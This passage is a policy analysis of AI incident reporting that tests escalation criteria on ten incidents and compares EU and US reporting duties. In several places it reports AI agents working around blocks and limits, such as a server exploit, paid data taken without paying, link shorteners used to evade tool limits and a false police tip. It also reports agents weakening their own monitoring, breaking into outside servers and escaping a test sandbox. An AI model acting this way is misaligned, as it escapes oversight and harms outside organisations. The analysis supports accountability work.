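3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the assessor escalates without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern.** Did earlier incidents within a set period have the same root cause? If so, the assessor treats them all as one.
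5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread.** Do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, escalating five, marking two for an alert and discarding three.

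| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed, with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
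| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | No severe harm, but a wider warning |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use out of scope |
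| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated material | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

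The criteria worked best for sudden, grave events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. The exclusions are more debatable. AI could have helped detect the danger before the school shooting but had no part in causing it. A government would still want to know that a developer had seen such a warning and not reported it. The OECD form could accommodate the case, since it lists "failure to act" and "human error" among the possible links between an AI system and an incident. Two assessors using different but credible schemes would therefore disagree about whether the event belonged in the system.

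The test is small, and the same team wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover several kinds of risk, so the rate of five escalations in ten is not an estimate of how often real incidents would qualify. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and suggest exercises with outside participants. Ten is also a slight overcount, because the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

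The two escalations that depended on adding up smaller harms are also less secure than they appear in the table. An assessor needs level 4 to escalate on severity, but when Gomez and colleagues used the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the sexualised images nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of combining these scores. They reasonably judged the total harm to be severe and escalated both cases, but that decision rested on their own judgement rather than on the scale.

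### Why grave incidents escape notice

Gomez and colleagues identified four features of existing rules that cause under-detection. They tested their own criteria on the ten incidents but did not apply the AI Act or California's SB 53 to each one, so their claims about those laws depend mainly on how they read the texts.

The most familiar cause is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that a thief has copied its weights, but what follows happens outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. Public health has a precedent in the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

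They misquote SB 53 slightly here, writing that a theft of weights counts if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". Under the definition that governs developers' reports, such a theft counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. They cite section 1107, which belongs to the law's chapter on whistleblowers, so they may have taken the wording from there. The correction strengthens their argument, because a theft that led only to modest financial losses would not be reportable on that ground.

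A second cause is judging incidents one at a time. Each of the Grok images might score 2 or 3 for severity, and if a regulator assessed them separately, none would reach the threshold, however many there were. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could result from "a single incident" and has no rule for combining incidents. The AI Act mentions harm that spreads "at scale", but Gomez and colleagues found no procedure in it for detecting a pattern.

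Some legal thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To decide whether an incident infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list all those obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data, which an engineer on call at night can't do. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. SB 53 does leave out that breach, but the gap is narrower than they imply, because those figures apply to catastrophic risk, and a single bodily injury is enough if the developer has lost control of a frontier model.

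The fourth cause is treating continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no clear start or end. If the figure triggers escalation, it does so permanently and officials will soon ignore it, but otherwise a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people is never reported to them. Gomez and colleagues admit that their own criteria have this flaw.

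The proposed remedy comes from banking, where firms expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot developer would similarly report an abnormal change, such as a rise in the share of users at risk from 0.07% to 0.10%, or roughly 200,000 more people. Developers would need to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. The developers also hold nearly all the data, so without common rules each would choose its own baseline.

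### Thresholds in the financial sector

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms, shows what testable thresholds look like. Gomez and colleagues list these:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

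A bank can find most of these figures in its own records within a day. They are far lower than California's billion-dollar threshold, so the authorities hear about problems of moderate size.

DORA's rules also require firms to add together incidents with the same root cause. Suppose a faulty update causes three outages at a payment company, each affecting 40,000 different clients. None of the outages exceeds the threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000. If firms had to assess only single incidents, the company could have the same failure every month and never cross the threshold.

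The thresholds would transfer only partly to AI, because they measure disruption to customers and an AI control incident may cause none. When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, no customers lost service and no second country was affected, so the event would probably have fallen below every threshold on the list. The rule on shared causes is easier to borrow, because it depends on how incidents are related and works with any measure of severity.

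### Anthropic's October report, judged twice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is a good test of that rule because it covers several small events. Anthropic described Claude models exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged that the events had "minimal real-world impact".

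The best-known event was a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) describes it, largely from Anthropic's own account. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On 18 July the model came to a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip about someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account.

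The other cases were more technical. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's server, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the server to run its own commands. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. The same model also obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) almost certainly describes this case. According to the article, the data were total vote counts and the model accessed no individual voter records. The 20 incomplete visa applications were part of the same set of disclosures.

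Gomez and colleagues wrote before these events became public, so the results below apply their criteria and are not their own findings. The events are assumed to be within scope, but an assessor who applied the AI Act's exemption for research and testing might discard them all at the second criterion.

| Event | Judged singly | Grouped by "persistence" | Grouped by live internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
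| Commands run on a university's server | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Tokens taken from a property map | Discard | Alert | Alert |
| State data obtained without paying | Discard | Alert | Alert |
| Incomplete visa applications | Discard | Alert | Alert |
| Link shorteners used to evade limits | Discard | Alert | Alert |
| False tip to the police | Discard | Discard | Alert |

Judged individually, none of the events comes close to severe harm. The university case warrants an alert as a near miss, because running commands on an outsider's server could have done real damage and other developers' agents might do the same. The other cases don't warrant one, though the property map comes closest. The state agency lost a fee, the State Department processed none of the visa forms, and the police ignored the tip. An assessor who saw these events one at a time would pass only the university case to other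 governments.

The events can be grouped only if they share a cause. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This description fits five of the six events, including the visa case, where the practice form had failed to load. The five events show the same weakness in more than one model and on several organisations' sites. That is enough for an alert covering all five, but their combined harm is still too small for escalation.

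The false tip doesn't fit a group defined by persistence, because nothing was blocking the model and Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content for its task. That definition leaves out the event that alarmed the public most. But the six events also share a cause in their surroundings. In each one, a model had live internet access during testing or internal use, and nothing stopped it in time. Gomez and colleagues allow for such "contextual" causes, and an assessor who groups the events by this one would include all six in the alert.

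A broader group could include more serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' or organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Adding these cases would extend the group to Britain and back to January. The group would probably still be an alert, because none of the known harm was severe. To escalate it, an assessor would have to find that Anthropic had lost control of its models, which would depend on what "control"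 means. Gomez and colleagues did not reach that finding about the coding agent that targeted a maintainer.

The severity of the tip is also open to dispute. Anthropic considered the whole set of cases much less serious than its earlier security incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. A scale based on injuries and money barely accounts for that complaint, or for the distress of people in the Grok images.

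Whoever names the cause of an incident largely decides how it is classified, and at present that is the developer. Only Anthropic could search its own records, and its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four security incidents. To find patterns itself, especially across companies, a regulator would need to know at least which model was involved, who developed it and when the event took place, all of which are optional on the OECD's form.

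## Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The EU's rules, set out in the AI Act, are probably the most developed of the "existing reporting arrangements" that the Paris Call signatories want to strengthen. The Act already applies in three of the nine signatory states (Finland, France and the Netherlands) and to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based.

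### Two duties in one law

The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that roughly matches the Paris Call's frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

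Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring product that another company has built on an OpenAI model. If the product unlawfully refused people credit because of their ethnic origin, the product's maker would report to a national authority under Article 73. If somebody used the underlying model to shut down a power grid, OpenAI would report to the AI Office under Article 55.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
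|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred |
| By when | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
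| Contents | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Not listed in the Act; the Commission has drafted a template |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Mostly a matter for member states |
| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 55 requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't specify how many days count as undue delay or which information is relevant. The Commission has since published a reporting template for the models Article 55 covers, and the Code of Practice gives the deadlines.

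Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The time limits in the table run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later analysis of the causes. The national authority then has seven days to take measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

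The penalties also differ. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches Article 55, intentionally or through negligence. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that it can also fine a company just for withholding information, misleading officials or obstructing their tests of a model, and that a US address does not protect a lab. For high-risk systems, the Act lists duties for which member states can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list includes the duty to have a procedure for reporting incidents, but not Article 73's duty to report them. The penalty for a provider that has a procedure but doesn't send a report depends on national law, so it could vary between countries.

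### When the duties apply

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and was in force by 29 July, when Orrick published its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The omnibus gave high-risk systems the longest delay. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the date for their providers to comply moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The reporting duty in Article 73 can have little practical effect until the rest of the high-risk rules apply. It arguably still started in August 2026 as planned, because it is in the Act's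 chapter on monitoring after sale, apart from the main requirements for high-risk systems.

The omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the omnibus into account, still gives 2 August 2025 as the start of their developers' obligations. Developers of models that were on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office has been able to enforce the obligations since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

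The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after the reporting duty began but before enforcement did. If the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, nobody could yet fine the company for failing to do so. It is unclear whether the Commission could now punish a breach from that period. That uncertainty would not apply to a developer that failed to report a similar event today.

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting serious incidents under Article 73. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), but no final version seems to have followed. The omnibus has postponed the Article 73 duty, which reduces the harm from the delay. However, companies have also been using the draft to interpret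 "serious incident" under Article 55, where the duty already applies.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) connects with the Paris Call on purpose and classification. Its first objective for reporting is an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and the Paris signatories use nearly the same phrase. For classification, the Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's incidents monitor and common reporting framework. If the Paris signatories also chose the OECD's form, a company with one incident in both France and Canada could describe it to both countries in the same terms.

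### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

A developer can meet Article 55 in its own way, but most of the large ones have signed the Code of Practice, which turns "without undue delay" into numbers of days. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
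| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Disrupted infrastructure has the shortest reporting deadline, shorter even than the deadline for a death. This order makes sense if the purpose is to contain damage, since a failing power grid can harm more people every hour. The five-day category is the most important for AI control incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would have five days to report it, whereas California's SB 53 would not require a report on that ground until somebody was hurt.

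The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and the developer's recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. By then the developer should have added an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The developer keeps the records for at least five years.

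Much of the information that is optional on the OECD's form is standard on this one. Reports normally include the date and the model, so the AI Office could check whether two reports concern the same model in the same month. A developer may also combine similar incidents in one report if they fall within the same reporting period. This is a modest version of the grouping by cause that Gomez and colleagues recommend, although the developer decides whether to group them.

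If the break-in at Hugging Face was a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline for OpenAI's first report depended on when the company recognised that its own models were involved. OpenAI said it learned of the problem from Hugging Face's disclosure, dated 16 July. If it recognised its models that day, the report was due on 21 July, the day it came forward publicly. If it was not sure until 21 July, the report was due on 26 July. The agents had been running code on Hugging Face's servers since 11 July, so a deadline counted from the event itself would have expired on 16 July, just as OpenAI was learning of the problem.

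The Code's reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. This is fair, because developers cannot report what they don't know about, but it gives the most time to those that monitor their agents least. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Four months passed before the public heard about it, and if OpenAI had not noticed the activity, the deadlines would not have started.

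At least six companies that signed the Paris Call had accepted the Code's deadlines more than a year before they agreed in the Call that information should be "timely". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed the Call, among the Code's signatories, together with Amazon and Google, which did not. The Commission's first list of the Code's signatories, from August 2025, also included Microsoft, Cohere and Domyn, which signed the Call too. Hugging Face, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs signed the Call but were not on that list, though they may have signed the Code since, and some of them may have no model large enough for Article 55 to apply.

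Signing the Code does not make it law, so the Commission could fine OpenAI for sending a report on the sixth day only if it showed a breach of the Act. But a developer that promised to report within five days and took twenty would find it hard to argue that the delay was not "undue".

### The first enforcement test

Until August 2026, the AI Office could talk to developers but could not compel them to answer. The Next Web reported that EU officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's new powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

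The Commission first used the powers in late August. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies.

In early September the Commission publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. The RubyGems disclosure followed within days. On 18 September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report. The researchers said that the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm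 any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably nothing to report. Even an attempted attack like the one the researchers described would not be a serious incident unless it did serious harm.

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly, because it had reported the Hugging Face break-in but neither RubyGems nor the German-language wiki that its agents had taken over. However, Hennis had discussed OpenAI's serious incident report on the wiki ten days earlier. Euractiv referred readers to its own article from earlier in the month, so OpenAI most likely filed the report after that article and Euractiv did not update the claim. OpenAI's reading of the duty then looks more inconsistent than narrow, because it reported a wiki full of chatter between agents, where the harm is hard to identify, but not an alleged attack on a software registry.

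On 14 October Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin, who summarised the Euronews story but had not verified it independently, wrote that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the break-in and the AI Office "judged the disclosure insufficient", which could suggest that the incident report itself was inadequate. In Constantin's account, the AI Office found a larger set of documents insufficient, including Anthropic's.

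Virkkunen's own statements are more cautious. In a speech in Dublin on the same day, she said the AI Office had started to enforce the rules and had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Five days earlier, she had told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the first requests went to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. She named no company on either occasion. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be part of a general round that began in August or a separate step aimed at these two companies. A request for information comes early in the process and is not a finding that a company broke the law.

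The topics Virkkunen listed do not include incident reporting. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Apart from the reporting duty, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models, so the AI Office could find that OpenAI's containment was inadequate without deciding whether the break-in was a serious incident. The case may well be the first test of the Act's limits, as Euronews described it, but still leave the reporting duty vague.

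It is also unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism from others in Brussels of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response.

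Even if the Commission enforced the duty strictly, there might be no independent external investigation after an incident, because, as GovAI points out, the EU does not require one. Under the Code, the developer writes its own analysis of the root cause. METR's investigators learned what the agents had been trying to do because OpenAI gave them access.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

OpenAI's report doesn't settle whether the Act required a report. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, while Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable and worry about future incidents.

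The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets its five-day deadline on the same basis. On this view, the break-in is clearly reportable, because agents got into a company's servers, ran their own code and took credentials.

That position is not binding, though. Article 3(49) lists four kinds of harm, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. The Commission cannot add a fifth through guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A developer contesting a fine would argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the four harms, such as serious damage to property. The Commission would probably answer that a major breach nearly always does. That argument is reasonable in the case of Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it is not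 certain to succeed.

This defence is weaker for a developer that has signed the Code, because it promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and would have to explain why it now thought the Act did not require such reports. OpenAI is in this position, which may be one reason why it reported without waiting for lawyers to agree. xAI accepted only the Code's chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains the deadlines. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it could make the narrow argument without contradicting an earlier promise.

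It will be harder to decide whether future incidents must be reported, because much depends on how far the agents happen to get. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test in the same way and find the same exposed credentials, but stop before using them. The containment failure and its lesson for other developers would be the same, but with no breach at an outside company and no damage, there would probably be nothing to report even on the Commission's generous reading. The exemption for research and testing could also take the case outside the Act altogether.

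### The Act and the Paris Call, route by route

The Paris signatories described three routes for sharing information, and the Act covers them very unevenly.

The Act is much stronger than the Call on reporting from companies to governments. Under the Act, a developer must report serious incidents to a named office or face a fine, while under the Call it has agreed only that sharing information with governments is valuable. The Act has no comparable requirement for governments to warn companies. If OpenAI reported a weakness that probably affects every developer, the Act would not oblige the AI Office to tell the others. The Call's wording does cover sharing information from governments to companies, but no government promises to do it.

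The Act handles information sharing between governments well inside the EU, where a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must pass it to the Commission at once. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement to protect it, but nothing requires them to make one. A British or Canadian regulator therefore has no right to see what OpenAI told the AI Office. The Call could add the most here, since six of the nine states that signed it are outside the EU.

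Reports on frontier models go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission did not sign the Call. The French, Dutch and Finnish governments signed it, but national authorities receive those reports only "as appropriate". The French government may therefore have promised to consider sharing reports it doesn't hold. The Commission shares the general aim. Uuk reported that Virkkunen pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security and called for closer cooperation among national safety organisations. But the Commission would have to agree before Article 55 reports could regularly reach the British or Canadian governments.

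When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. A report to the AI Office would not have helped the Australian government, because neither the Act nor the Call, which Australia has not signed, entitles it to a copy.

Between AI companies, the Act imposes no duty to share incidents. The Call names this route but goes no further than recognising its value.

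The other large difference is that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents, while the Call's wording extends to control incidents and precursor signals. The two give quite different results when applied to OpenAI's cases from 2026.

| Event | Reportable under the Act? | Within the Call's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably, but disputed | Yes, as a cyber and a control incident |
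| Alleged attack on RubyGems | Doubtful, as no serious harm is known | Yes, if the researchers are right |
| Occupation of the German wiki | Doubtful, though OpenAI reported it | Probably, as a control incident |
| Agents weakening their own monitoring | No | Yes, as a control incident |
| Unsanctioned message boards in training | No | Perhaps, as a precursor signal |

The last column assumes the broad reading of "control incident", which depends on what the developer intended its agents to do. It also assumes that each event was "serious" or "material" enough to qualify, though the signatories have not said how to decide that. On a narrow reading, only the break-in and the weakened monitoring would clearly count as control incidents.

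The AI Office may still learn about the events in the lower rows. Developers that signed the Code have to consider near misses when they update their reports on a model, and the AI Office can now demand information even where no duty to report exists. But an update may come months after the event, and an official can only ask about weakened monitoring after getting some hint of it.

The Call could help with these events in two ways. A company could treat its wording as a reason to tell the AI Office about a control incident that the law doesn't cover, as OpenAI seems to have done with the wiki. Or the Commission could add control incidents to its final guidance and the next version of the Code, citing the Call as evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI already accept the idea. The guidance would still not be binding, but a deadline in the Code would at least set a date by which signatories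 are expected to report.

Without such a step, the Call is weaker than the Act wherever both apply, because it has no equivalent of the five-day deadline, the update every four weeks or the fine of 3% of turnover. The signatories' promise to comply with safety standards may not bring in the Act's rules, because it covers only standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and the AI Office is an EU body. A government would probably dismiss that distinction as a quibble, but a company's lawyer might take it seriously.

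## Reporting duties in the United States and other countries

Three American states have passed laws that require developers to report incidents involving frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the leading developers are American, so these laws matter well beyond the three states. The federal government did not sign the Paris Call and has no general reporting duty. No signatory state outside the EU appears to have a comparable law in force.

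### The three state laws

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
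| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| First public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The California deadlines come from Mayer Brown's (2025) summary. The New York and Illinois deadlines come from the statutes themselves, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

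All three laws define a critical safety incident, the event that must be reported, in almost the same words. New York and Illinois will receive reports sooner than California, but the reports won't cover more kinds of incident. If the break-in at Hugging Face was below California's threshold, a repeat in 2027 would also be below the thresholds in New York and Illinois.

The shorter deadline was a compromise. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15 days, and legislators got 72 hours in the version she signed in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also won the "reasonable belief" test, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. A California developer can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is finished, but in New York and Illinois the reporting period can start during the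 investigation. This partly answers Arnold and Llerena's complaint that a developer must report only once it knows things that an investigation would have to establish.

The duty applies to any "frontier developer", anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

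Under these laws, only "large" frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case, as the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides for SB 53. A smaller company with a very large model still has to report but can't be fined if it doesn't.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's law originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

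One weakness of the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is that none of the laws names the authority a developer must contact. The authority must be one "with jurisdiction" and "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a police force. If an agent has tampered with a hospital in Lyon, the appropriate authority is presumably French, and a developer in San Francisco would have 24 hours to identify and contact it.

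### Contents and confidentiality

A report to any of the three states can be very short. In New York and Illinois, it covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. California's form has the same four items, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the section. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The states don't require a root-cause analysis or a final report, both of which developers promise to provide under the EU's Code of Practice.

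New York's new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". A rule requiring a root-cause analysis within 60 days would bring New York's requirements close to the Code's without another vote in the legislature.

The public will see little of this information because all three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". Each state will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated figures. Illinois has until 2029 to produce its first summary, so the public may wait two years to learn about an incident in the law's first week, and the summary will not name the developer.

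Illinois and New York have different rules on passing reports to other governments, which matters for the Paris Call. Illinois may send them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign governments, which are not on the list. It must first weigh trade secrets and security. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. Read literally, that could include the British or Canadian government, but nobody has tested this reading, and the drafters were probably thinking of American agencies.

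The states will also receive confidential summaries of any assessments that large developers make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must send these every three months or on another agreed schedule. California collects them through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries may be the best place in American law for what the Paris Call terms precursor signals. An agent weakening its own monitoring would seldom count as a critical safety incident, but a careful assessment of internal risks ought to mention it. However, the laws require only a summary of whatever assessment the developer has made, so a cursory assessment would give the states little information.

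Illinois goes furthest towards checking whether companies report incidents. From 2028, a large developer must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law's rules on its safety framework, which must cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. An auditor might therefore find an incident that the company had not reported, although the law does not specifically require auditors to look for one.

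### What California has heard so far

California has apparently not published a count of the notices it has received under SB 53. The closest thing to an account comes from Mission Local's report on a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether companies are ignoring the law or have had no incidents that meet its reporting threshold. The second explanation is plausible, because the state says that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

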